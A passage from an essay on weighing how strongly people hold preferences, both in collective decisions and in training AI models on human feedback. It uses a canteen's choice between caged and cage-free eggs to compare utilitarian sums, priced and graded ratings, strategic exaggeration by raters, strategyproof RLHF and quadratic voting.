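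Even equal votes can come close to this result if people who don't care abstain. The advocates would win an optional vote in the canteen if at least 81 of the 90 didn't vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view may not help the advocates, though. They define stakes by how a decision affects someone's interests, in the sense of human flourishing, and they say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to earn more power. An advocate's life may go about as well whichever eggs the canteen buys, while the ninety pay for their lunches. Angell and Huseby, who also want votes to reflect stakes, argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighting faces serious objections, and they defend a different criterion based on personal autonomy.

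### The case against

Adding up strengths of preference in effect gives an advocate twenty times as many votes as any other diner. This conflicts with equal weight for each person's opinion, which *Equality of power and fair public decision making* describes as what many political theorists take to be the defining feature of democracy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal respect requires equal power only where stakes are equal. Their reply works well for a town's control over its own parks. It works less well in the canteen, where somebody first has to rule that the advocates' concern is twenty times as large as their neighbours', and the neighbours may not accept that person's authority. A more modest response is to give everybody the same total influence across many decisions and let them choose where to use it, as quadratic voting and some forms of bargaining do.

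**The utility monster.** In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a creature that gets far more pleasure out of anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. In a mild version, a single diner who gains 46 units from cage-free eggs would outweigh a loss of 45 units among the ninety who prefer caged eggs, and so decide what the whole canteen buys. One answer is that no real person is like Nozick's monster, so a developer who finds one should suspect an error in the data. Another is to normalise the scores so that no one counts for more than 1 in total. If each of the ninety has a range of 200 units, their combined score for caged eggs is 0.225. A lone diner could still beat them, but only if eggs made up more than 22.5% of everything that person cared about. Normalising also means that someone who really does have more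 suffering at stake than other people gets no extra weight for it.

Deciding by total strength of preference gives people a reason to be angrier than they need to be. Ten advocates with a stake of 4 units each would lose to the ninety by 40 to 45, but they would win if they worked themselves up to 10 units each. Their opponents could do the same. If ten of the ninety came to resent the advocates so much that each would lose 6.5 units from seeing them win, the ninety's total stake would reach 105, against the advocates' 100, and caged eggs would win. Sincere anger at least has a drawback for the people who feel it, because they suffer more when they lose, but pretended anger has no such drawback. Harsanyi wanted to exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, from the sum. That would deal with the resentful ten, but someone would have to judge which strong feelings are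 respectable, and the sum was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

**Strong beliefs.** In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), the political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes wanting something intensely from believing something strongly. For decisions that call for a judgment, he questions whether the strength of a belief should affect the result in the way the strength of a want should. For example, a juror who is passionately sure that the defendant is guilty doesn't get two votes. Jones asks how far this counts against pressure groups, vote trading and systems in which voters spread points across issues, since these processes respond to intensity but don't distinguish strong beliefs from intense wants. *Impartiality and democracy* (Jeffers 2022) raises a related objection to vote-credit schemes, appealing to the role that impartial moral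 judgments play in elections.

This is the most serious objection to the advocates, because their position is mostly a belief. They think caging hens is wrong, and they would presumably say so even if they never ate in the canteen. But if the question is whether caging is wrong, the ninety's wish for a cheaper lunch shouldn't count as a vote either. The right procedure would be to ask all hundred people what they think of cages. Some of the ninety might well agree with the advocates, just as many Swiss No voters disapproved of large fattening units.

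Strong beliefs can also deserve extra weight when they are more likely to be true. When independent judges answer the same yes-or-no question, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If each of the ninety is right about animal welfare 55% of the time, their combined weight is 18.1. If each of the ten advocates is right 80% of the time, their combined weight is 13.9 and they lose. If each is right 90% of the time, it is 22.0 and they win. The weight depends on accuracy, which a developer would have to check by some means other than asking how strongly people feel. The formula also assumes independent judgments, and the advocates' judgments aren't independent if they have all read the same leaflets.

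**Beliefs about very high stakes.** The problem gets harder when people disagree about how much is at stake for others. An advocate who thinks a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's might report a stake of thousands of units, which would outweigh everyone else's in almost any sum. In recent discussions of how a very powerful AI should combine everyone's values, some people favour "deep democracy", a system that would respond to all of a person's values and not only to whether they are in the majority. Supporters argue that majority rule, even with protection for minority rights, gives far too little weight to people who think one issue matters astronomically more than others believe. They also argue that people with unusual values would get much more of what they want under deep democracy than under ordinary voting. Sceptics reply that there is no neutral way to decide when someone's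 belief that the stakes are enormous should give them extra influence. They seem right, since the extra weight would go to whoever held the most extreme view, whether or not it was any good. Limiting each person's total influence would reduce this problem, but it would not settle how much a hen's suffering matters.

### Whose stake the sum counts

The advocates' 100 units are a poor substitute for the hens' interests. At three eggs a week each, and about 300 eggs a year from each hen, the hundred diners need about 50 hens. If the same system ordered for ten canteens with 1,000 diners, and the ten advocates were still the only ones, the other 990 people would lose 495 units between them. Caged eggs would then win unless the advocates' concern grew almost fivefold, even though a switch would benefit ten times as many hens. Likewise, if cage-free barns turned out to be much worse for hens than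 the advocates believed, each advocate's 10 units would stay the same until they found out.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle suggests a better way to include the hens. It rests on a more basic principle, that all individuals should have their interests represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so, and trustees should act for those who can't, such as young children and future generations. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention that animals could be included too. The right trustee is whoever is most likely to take correct account of the interests in question, perhaps an animal advocate, a vet or a welfare scientist. The advocates would then have power because the hens have a stake, however upset the advocates themselves were. If all hundred diners lost 0.5 units each, and there were no advocates at all, cage-free eggs would still win as long as each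 of the 50 hens gained more than 1 unit. Estimating that gain would be harder than comparing two people, because Harsanyi's method relies on shared psychological laws, and people know much less about those that apply to hens.

Counting the hens directly would bring back an objection that Dworkin made to external preferences. Dworkin imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences too, each swimmer benefits twice, once from their own preference and again from someone else's wish on their behalf. Dworkin called this double counting and thought it violated each person's right to equal treatment.

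The objection has little force in the original egg case, because nothing else in the sum counts the hens' interests. Leaving out the advocates' preference would remove the hens from the decision, while a diner's preference for a cheaper lunch would still count. The objection is stronger once the hens have trustees. If the sum included 50 units for the hens and another 100 for the advocates' wish that the hens be better off, it would count the hens' interests twice.

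The advocates might also have something to gain. One who lies awake over the cages would sleep better if they were gone, and that is as much a personal benefit as a cheaper lunch. Suppose this relief were worth 2 units to each of the ten advocates. If each hen gained 1 unit, cage-free eggs would have 50 + 20 = 70 units in their favour and 45 against. If each hen gained only half a unit, the two sides would be level at 45, and the result would depend on how accurately someone had measured the hens' welfare.

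## Ratings, willingness to pay and strategic exaggeration

To add up how strongly people hold their preferences, a developer needs a number from each person, and the obvious way to get one is to ask. The developer could have the hundred people in the canteen rate how much they care about cage-free eggs, or say what they would pay for them. But the same number may mean different things from different people, and anyone who knows that bigger numbers count for more has a reason to exaggerate.

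### Asking raters for a price

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need to ask how strong people's preferences are, because comparisons alone can't identify the best model even when only one person's preferences matter. In their proof, two models give different answers to only two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. Two developers agree on this but disagree about which prompt is more important, so one should choose model 1 and the other should choose model 2. Both would click on the same answers, so a training method that uses only clicks must give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

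For example, one model might fix a dangerous mistake in its medical advice while another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model would win two comparisons out of three. Bradley–Terry scores would make both improvements look about the same size, because nearly everyone would choose safe advice over dangerous advice and correct spelling over a mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for willingness to pay. Their labellers picked the better of two answers, then stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs this way and said it took roughly 6–10% longer than only picking the better answer. The prices look sensible. One labeller would pay 6.34 for a proper answer to a computing question instead of an error message, and 0.13 for the better of two accurate explanations of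 the term "nuclear family".

The researchers then changed DPO, which trains a model directly on clicks, so that the gap between two answers' scores had to match the stated price. On pairs not used in training, the new version's squared error in predicting the prices was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. The new version had an advantage because only it was trained on prices, but that training wouldn't have helped if the prices were pure noise. The prices therefore contain information that clicks miss.

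They also tested whether this produced better models:

| Test | Trained on clicks | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that the labeller preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred answer in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, counting each pair by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
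| Won against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

In the first two tests, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which one they preferred. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. The other tests used full training runs, where prices hardly changed how often the model favoured the right answer overall, but it did better on improvements with high prices and worse on style. In a separate run with simulated preferences, training on strengths raised the average score by 50%. This is good evidence that strength of preference is useful in training, though both models still lost nearly all their contests with GPT-4.

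### What a price leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum's method solves a different problem from the canteen's. They say they are optimising for one preference, the developer's, so they don't have to combine the preferences of different people. The five labellers stand in for that developer, even though they agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

To put the labellers on a common scale, the researchers divide each person's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. A person's prices still differ between prompts, so a medical mistake still counts for more than a clumsy sentence, but the scaling removes differences between people in how much they care overall.

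Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation would change the result in the egg case. Suppose everybody prices ten canteen decisions, one of which is about eggs. The ten advocates would pay $10 for cage-free eggs and 50 cents to get their way on each of the others. The other ninety people would pay 50 cents on every decision, including 50 cents to keep caged eggs. The standard deviation is about $3 for each advocate and about 50 cents for everyone else. After the division, each advocate's price for eggs counts as about 3.3 and everyone else's counts as 1, so caged eggs win by 90 to 33. The advocates would win only if eggs were one of a hundred or so decisions.

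Leaving the prices alone creates another problem, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose a unit of benefit is worth $1 to each of the ninety, but the advocates are students, to whom a dollar matters two and a half times as much. Each advocate would offer $4 for the same 10 units, and together they would offer $40, less than the others' $45. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they already have, which is reasonable for small sums but doesn't mean that a dollar is worth the same to different people.

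Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for income, since being richer raises all of a person's prices in about the same proportion. But caring more about everything has the same effect. If someone offers twice as much as a neighbour for every improvement, they may be richer or may care twice as much, and a developer can't tell which from the prices. Correcting for income therefore also removes some of the difference in how much people care.

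Nobody in the study actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research finding that real and hypothetical payments don't differ much. That may be true for chatbot answers, where a labeller gains nothing by stating a false price. It is much less reassuring when the price decides what a hundred people eat, because someone could then gain by exaggerating.

### Graded comparisons

A simpler approach is to let raters say in words how much better one answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 experimented with four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, use seven levels from −3 to +3. Whitfill and Slocum object that such grades are still ordinal in one respect, because a 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as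 a 1, so somebody has to decide how much each grade is worth.

Developers have mostly chosen by hand how much each grade of preference counts. One method trains the reward model to score the better answer higher by a set margin, such as 3 points for "significantly better" and none for "negligibly better". Another multiplies each example's influence on training by 3, 2 or 1, depending on its grade. A third converts the grades into target probabilities that the better answer wins, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better".

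In the egg case, suppose the ten advocates call cage-free eggs significantly better and the other ninety prefer caged eggs by the mildest grade. As before, a negative fitted gap means caged eggs win.

| How training uses the grade | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | −2.20 |
| Sets a margin of 3 or 0 points | −2.09 |
| Multiplies the example's influence by 3 or 1 | −1.10 |
| Converts it to a probability of 95% or 65% | −0.36 |

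All of these methods choose caged eggs. The margin barely helps because there is a limit to how hard one example can pull on a score, and an advocate's plain click already pulls at 90% of that limit. Multiplying an example's influence would let the advocates win only if a strong preference counted more than nine times as much as a mild one, instead of three times. With probabilities, the advocates would win if the developer lowered the mildest grade from 65% to just under 55%. Whoever picked these numbers presumably wanted to make a reward model more accurate and probably wasn't thinking about minorities, but the numbers determine how much a minority's intensity counts.

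Afsharrad and colleagues learn the values from the data instead. Their model estimates a score gap for each pair of answers and the boundaries at which raters switch from one grade to the next. On 448 test comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

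Shifting the training labels by one grade hardly changed the results, even when all of them were shifted, because the boundaries moved to compensate. A panel in which everyone habitually overstates might therefore do little harm. Problems arise when only some people overstate, since the method uses the same boundaries for everybody.

### Exaggerating on a scale

Suppose the canteen asks everyone to rate cage-free eggs from −10 to 10 and adds up the ratings, with one point for each unit of gain or loss. If everybody is honest, cage-free eggs win by 100 to 45. The advocates are already at the top of the scale, so they can't exaggerate, but the other ninety can. If six of them wrote −10 instead of −0.5, caged eggs would win by 102 to 100.

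The advocates would have room to exaggerate if they cared less. Suppose each of them gained 4 units instead of 10:

| Who exaggerates | Total for cage-free | Total for caged | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 45 | Caged |
| Only the advocates | 100 | 45 | Cage-free |
| Only the other ninety | 40 | 900 | Caged |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | Caged |

If only the advocates exaggerate, they win a decision that honest ratings would have given to the others. If everyone exaggerates, each rating is either 10 or −10, so adding them up is the same as taking a majority vote. With two options, only honesty keeps people from exaggerating, because a more extreme rating can only help their side.

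Something similar happens with more options. In the model in *Overstating*, strategic voters exaggerate in large elections with several candidates, and different voting rules end up with the same possible results, so offering voters more grades hardly changes who can win. *Preference Intensity Representation* gives conditions under which two scoring rules become equivalent in this way, and notes that these results don't hold for small electorates. A few friends rating restaurants may therefore find a ten-point scale useful even if they all rate somewhat strategically.

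The full version of OpenAI's CoVal data, which uses ratings from −10 to 10, gives a lot of weight to a criterion that a single participant wrote and rated highly. A participant who knew this and wanted influence would write as many criteria as possible and give each a 10.

Removing the limits on the scale makes things worse. If the ninety changed their ratings from −0.5 to −1.2, they would win by 108 to 100. The advocates could respond with 11 each and win by 110 to 108. The losing side always has a reason to write a larger number, so there is no point at which both sides would stop. Any one of the ninety could also outweigh all the advocates by writing −1,000. Hypothetical prices have the same weakness, because people can say they would pay a million dollars for an egg without having to pay it.

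### Clicks and rankings

A rater choosing between two canteen orders cannot inflate a score, but can still gain influence by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

Suppose each of the ninety loses only 0.2 units from cage-free eggs, and that people choose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. The ninety pick cage-free eggs 45% of the time, the advocates pick them almost every time, and cage-free eggs win with 50.5% of the clicks. If two of the ninety decide to click on caged eggs every time, that share falls to 49.6% and caged eggs win. If all ninety do it, the share falls to 10%. The advocates cannot exaggerate in response because they already choose cage-free eggs almost every time, so this kind of exaggeration helps only people with mild preferences.

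This incentive disappears if everybody answers consistently. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary RLHF is then strategyproof, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the trained model keeps some randomness instead of always giving the top-scoring answer. Unlike inconsistent clicks, though, consistent ones contain no information about how much anyone cares.

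With three or more options, raters can also gain by burying a rival, which means ranking it below its true place in their preferences. This matters for reward models because they rank answers by Borda count when preferences are mixed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this ranking gives annotators an incentive to misreport.

Suppose the canteen is choosing between caged eggs, cage-free eggs and porridge. The people there rank them as follows:

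- 49 people prefer caged eggs, then cage-free, then porridge.
- 41 people prefer cage-free eggs, then caged, then porridge.
- 10 people prefer porridge, then caged eggs, then cage-free.

An option scores one point each time someone ranks it above another option.

| Who buries a rival | Caged | Cage-free | Porridge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 149 | 131 | 20 | Caged |
| Cage-free supporters | 108 | 131 | 61 | Cage-free |
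| Cage-free and caged supporters | 108 | 82 | 110 | Porridge |

The 41 cage-free supporters can win by pretending to prefer porridge to caged eggs. If the 49 people who want caged eggs also pretend to prefer porridge to cage-free eggs, porridge wins, even though all 90 people in the two groups like it least.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as picking the option that beats every other one-on-one. These would be an improvement but wouldn't solve the problem. With honest rankings, caged eggs beat cage-free by 59 to 41 and porridge by 90 to 10. If the cage-free supporters rank caged eggs last, porridge beats caged eggs by 51 to 49. Caged eggs still beat cage-free, and cage-free beats porridge, so no option beats both others. The result would depend on how the rule breaks the cycle.

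### Why honesty and intensity conflict

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed that dictatorships, in which one particular person's favourite always wins, are the only strategyproof voting rules, meaning rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Their result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, applies to rules that always pick a single winner, where at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking of them. Gibbard later extended it to rules that involve chance, showing that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

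The theorem doesn't apply when there are just two options, and majority rule is strategyproof in that case. But a strategyproof rule for two options still can't use the strengths that people report, unless it charges them something. To see why, fix what the other 99 people say and consider one advocate. Let q(r) be the chance that the canteen buys cage-free eggs if the advocate reports a strength of r. An advocate who gains v units has an expected gain of

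v × q(r)

Whatever the size of v, this is largest when q(r) is largest. If reporting 10 gave a better chance than reporting 4, an advocate with a stake of 4 would report 10. The rule can remove that incentive only by making q(r) the same for every positive r, so the strength the advocate reports has no effect. The same reasoning applies to people who want caged eggs. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof rules as offering each person a menu that their own report can't enlarge and giving them their favourite item on it. With only two kinds of eggs, and nothing to give up in return, everyone on the same side picks the same item.

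One rule of this sort draws a person at random and does what they want. Nobody has any reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. The canteen would buy cage-free eggs a tenth of the time, however much the advocates cared. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such lotteries can be worse than the best result by an unlimited factor, and their worst case is a small group with a very strong preference against a large majority with a weak one. They found no such pattern in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the lottery lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. The egg case is much closer to their worst case than those datasets are.

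A rule can use intensity if the developer already knows it without having to ask. In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) studied decisions between two options without payments. They found that the best truthful rule, by the utilitarian standard, is a weighted vote like the one Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, with weights based on how much each person can be expected to gain if their favourite wins. But if the canteen gave extra votes to members of the local animal welfare society, people could join just to get them, so the developer would have to base the weights on something hard to fake.

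Another possibility is to count everyone equally but lower the threshold for one option. If past experience suggests that people who ask for cage-free eggs care roughly twenty times as much as people who don't, the canteen could buy them whenever at least five of the hundred ask. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and in the egg case it gives the same result as the utilitarian sum. But it relies on typical intensity, so it would give the wrong result if the five people who asked cared only slightly. Ballots on farm animals show that much of the support for welfare rules is mild.

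Without such knowledge, majority voting is often the best rule available. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) studied choices between two options where nothing distinguishes the people or the options beforehand. In many of these settings, majority voting gives people the highest expected benefit of any strategyproof rule that treats everybody alike. They found exceptions where people's preferences are correlated.

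### What one dishonest rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training. In its setup, a few labellers each compare many pairs of answers, and the developer estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of an answer. The developer then looks for the AI model that gives the labellers the most total benefit.

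One of their examples shows how a labeller can gain by lying. In canteen terms, suppose lunch A scores ½ on price and ½ on hen welfare, while lunch B is cheaper and scores ¾ on price but 0 on hen welfare. One labeller cares only about price and the other only about hens. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the canteen serves A. But if the first labeller claims to dislike hen welfare as much as they like low prices, A's total drops to ½ and the canteen serves B. The lie raises the first labeller's benefit from ½ to ¾ and cuts the second's from ½ to 0.

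A single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises total benefit. Suppose a canteen is choosing between two suppliers. One offers what 99 of 100 labellers want, and the other offers only a tiny benefit to the remaining labeller. The second supplier's boxes are bright red, which nobody cares about, but the remaining labeller claims to care enormously about red boxes, and the canteen switches to that supplier. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form in their proof. The honest labellers can't easily notice the lie, since someone might really like red boxes.

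They also prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one labeller dictates the method's choice. If that labeller's favourite lunch is worth 1 unit to them and about nothing to anyone else, while another lunch is worth almost 1 unit to everybody, the method picks the favourite and gets a total of about 1 when it could have had nearly k. With 100 labellers, that is about 1% of what was possible. Always choosing between the same two lunches is no better, because both might be worthless. The 1/k limit is a worst case and requires at least three options. Majority rule does much better in the egg case.

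Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method uses medians and aims to be nearly strategyproof. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature. Then it picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within that margin. Medians discourage exaggeration because a labeller who is already above the median doesn't move it by going higher. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. This holds if the model can vary each feature independently, which they have to assume, but real features tend to come in bundles, like low prices and caged hens.

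With the median, the majority wins the egg case again. Ten people have a weight of 10 on cage-free eggs and ninety have a weight of −0.5, so the median is −0.5 and the canteen buys caged eggs. It would still buy them if the advocates' weight were a million. When the developer knows the weights exactly, only the sign of the median matters, and that depends on which side has more people.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best total as labellers and data increase, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large panel. This is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around a central value. In the canteen, however, the average weight is +0.55 and the median is −0.5, and a panel of a million people in the same proportions would have the same gap. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases like this, where a few people care a lot and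 most care a little.

### Paying people to be honest

The conflict between honest reporting and measuring how strongly people care depends on reports being free. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions several ways of using payments to get truthful feedback from labellers, who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. One family, named VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges people for the harm their reports do to everyone else.

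In the egg case, suppose one unit is worth a dollar to everybody, and one of the ninety reports −60 to turn the total against cage-free eggs. The other 99 people's reports add up to $100 in favour and $44.50 against, so changing the result costs them $55.50. The person who changed it has to pay that amount to avoid a loss of 50 cents, whereas an honest report would have cost nothing. Each advocate can also report honestly for free, because removing any one of them leaves $90 in favour and $45 against, and the result doesn't change.

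This deters exaggeration by individuals but not by groups. Suppose the advocates gain only $4 each but agree to report $10 each. They win by $100 to $45. Since the result would be the same without any one of them, none pays anything. Campaigners and their opponents are the people most likely to organise like this.

Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version rewards agreement, which is a bad idea when raters disagree about values. If nine in ten people on a panel prefer caged eggs, an animal advocate would earn more by choosing them too. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labellers bonuses for accuracy, which they measured by agreement. That makes sense for catching careless work on factual questions, but on a question about animals it would reward the minority for hiding their views. A more sophisticated scheme, the Bayesian truth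 serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so raters with unpopular views don't automatically earn less.

### Whether people really do this

All of this assumes that people will work out how the system uses their answers and adjust them accordingly. Most paid raters have little reason to do so. A crowdworker judging egg orders for a canteen they will never visit gains nothing by answering falsely, and probably doesn't know how the developer combines the answers.

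There is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people use it. Some participants were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much. Nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many like them. However, these people were trying to improve their own recommendations and weren't competing over a shared decision.

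An experiment on fairness is closer to the advocates' position. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Across five studies, people who knew their choices would train an AI to make proposals changed how they played to teach it to be fair, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. They kept playing this way later, after hearing that their choices no longer trained anything.

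Most people may not pay enough attention to exaggerate strategically. In the follow-up study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could read about how their choices would train an AI. Most chose not to, and those who agreed to the training without reading about it behaved like people who had never heard of it. Those who did read rejected more unfair offers. If the same thing happened in the canteen, the advocates would be most likely to read the instructions, and the ninety would mostly click through without reading. That would help the advocates under a rule that adds up ratings, since they would do most of the exaggerating.

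These experiments don't show that people lie about what they want. Someone who rejects an unfair offer in order to teach an AI about fairness may be expressing a sincere view about how it should treat people. Likewise, a person might buy caged eggs for themselves and still choose cage-free eggs when training a system that orders for a whole canteen, just as many Californians bought caged eggs and voted to ban them. The second choice is about what the canteen should buy, which is the question the developer needs to settle. A developer who compared it with the person's own shopping might wrongly conclude that it was insincere.

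## Quadratic voting

Rating scales invite exaggeration because people give up nothing by choosing a bigger number. In quadratic voting, people can cast as many votes as they like on an issue, but v votes cost v squared, in dollars or in credits that everybody receives equally. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, and the side with more votes wins. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, describe it as a market in influence, where people give up influence on questions they hardly care about to have more on the questions that matter to them.

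### Why the price is a square

Suppose one unit of benefit is worth a dollar to everybody in the canteen. A diner who would gain u dollars if their side won believes that each vote they buy raises its chance of winning by p. Buying v votes is then worth

p × u × v − v²

to that diner. Every vote adds the same expected benefit, p × u, but each costs more than the last, and at v votes the cost is rising at a rate of 2v. The diner should stop buying when the two are equal, which happens at

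v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, a person who cares twenty times as much buys twenty times as many votes. Adding up the votes then picks the same side as adding up everyone's gains and losses.

Lalley and Weyl prove that no other pricing rule always does this. If v votes cost v to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to u^(1/(a − 1)), and that is proportional to u only when a is 2. In the egg case, the utilitarian sum sides with ten advocates against 90 other diners, by 100 to 45, but it would not side with one advocate against 99 others, by 10 to 49.5. Of the prices in this table, only the square gets both right:

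| Cost of v votes | Votes an advocate buys for each vote another diner buys | Ten advocates against 90 | One advocate against 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 400 | Win, 4,000 to 90 | Wins, 400 to 99 |
| v² | 20 | Win, 200 to 90 | Loses, 20 to 99 |
| v³ | 4.5 | Lose, 45 to 90 | Loses, 4.5 to 99 |
| Extremely steep | 1 | Lose, 10 to 90 | Loses, 1 to 99 |

If the price of each additional vote rises extremely steeply, everybody buys one vote and the result is majority rule. If every vote has the same price, the few people who care most can decide the outcome. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a project that would earn one person $1,000 and cost each opponent $50. Votes cost $1, and each raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is worth $10 to the supporter, who buys a lot of them, and 50 cents to an opponent, who buys none. The project goes ahead even if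 there are more than twenty opponents, who together lose more than the supporter gains.

When votes are sold at a flat price, each additional vote matters less as more are bought, until only the person with the most at stake still finds another worth buying. Suppose one of the ninety had a family farm that sold caged eggs and would lose 11 units. Cage-free eggs would still have the larger sum, 100 to 55.5, but at a flat price the farmer would outbid all ten advocates.

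### Buying votes on eggs

If each vote raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, an advocate buys half a vote for 25 cents. Each of the other ninety buys a fortieth of a vote for less than a tenth of a cent. Cage-free eggs win 5 votes to 2.25, the same ratio as 100 to 45. A different value of p would change the number of votes but not the ratio.

Exaggerating is now expensive. One of the ninety would have to spend about $7.70 on almost 2.8 votes to reverse the result alone and avoid a loss of 50 cents.

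Posner and Weyl would return the money to the voters in equal shares. They say this fully compensates people with mild preferences even when they lose, but the refund covers only what those people spent on votes. In the canteen, each of the ninety would get back about 2.6 cents and still be 50 cents worse off because of the eggs.

All of this depends on everyone agreeing about p. Posner and Weyl accept that this assumption is less accurate in small groups, where someone with an extreme preference knows that the vote is unusual and the others don't. They report simulations in which groups of a few dozen almost always reached efficient results. The worry in large groups is that when one side clearly has more at stake, its victory looks certain, so hardly anyone buys votes and someone with an extreme preference could buy the election cheaply. Lalley and Weyl's analysis implies that such a person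 is less likely to exist as the population grows.

*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) also looks at voters who are unsure what other people want. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so supporters of the expected loser usually expect a closer vote than their opponents do, and buy more votes for the same stake. In the canteen, this would change the result only if the ninety thought a vote was more than 2.2 times as likely to matter as the advocates thought it was. Weyl measures mistakes on a scale from 0%, when every decision is right, to 100%, when every decision is wrong. Quadratic voting never scored above 5% in these examples. In one based on California's 2008 vote on gay marriage, it scored 4% and majority rule scored 47%.

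These figures are encouraging, but Weyl helped invent the rule and co-founded a company to sell it. He also acknowledges that the paper proves nothing rigorously. He has at least 90% confidence in its "claims" and about 75% in its "conjectures".

### Spending equal credits

The canteen could give everybody 100 credits to spend across many decisions instead of using money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the original proposal used real money for yes-or-no decisions, and that other researchers later extended it to several issues at once.

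If the ten advocates spend all their credits on eggs, they cast ten votes each, or 100 in total. The other ninety can block them by casting slightly more than 1.11 votes each, which takes about 1.23 credits per person. If they spend only one credit each, they cast 90 votes and lose. The advocates therefore depend on the ninety preferring to spend a little over 1% of their credits on other issues.

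The advocates probably care about more than eggs. If they split their credits equally between eggs and another cause, each casts about 7.1 votes on eggs. Their total falls to about 71, so they lose to ninety people who spend one credit each and cast 90 votes. With four equal causes, the advocates' total falls to 50. Spreading their credits gives them more votes overall but makes them less likely to win on any one issue.

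Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give a formula for how someone should divide a budget. With 100 credits, the best number of votes on an issue is

10 × u / √(u₁² + u₂² + … )

where u is the person's stake in that issue and the square root covers every issue on the ballot. So the votes show how much eggs matter to someone compared with everything else on the list. This makes equal credits a kind of normalisation.

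If everybody, advocates included, has 0.5 units at stake in each of the other decisions, cage-free eggs win only when there are more than 100 of those decisions. With nine other decisions, the ninety spread their credits evenly, cast about 3.2 votes each on eggs and win by 285 to 99. Fewer decisions are enough if people care more about them. If there are only nine, each would have to be worth about 1.7 units to everybody for cage-free eggs to win.

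The formula also assumes that a vote is equally likely to change the outcome on every issue. A diner who thinks the egg vote is already settled should spend the credits on other issues. The advocates could therefore win because their opponents were complacent, or lose because they themselves had given up.

### A test on California propositions

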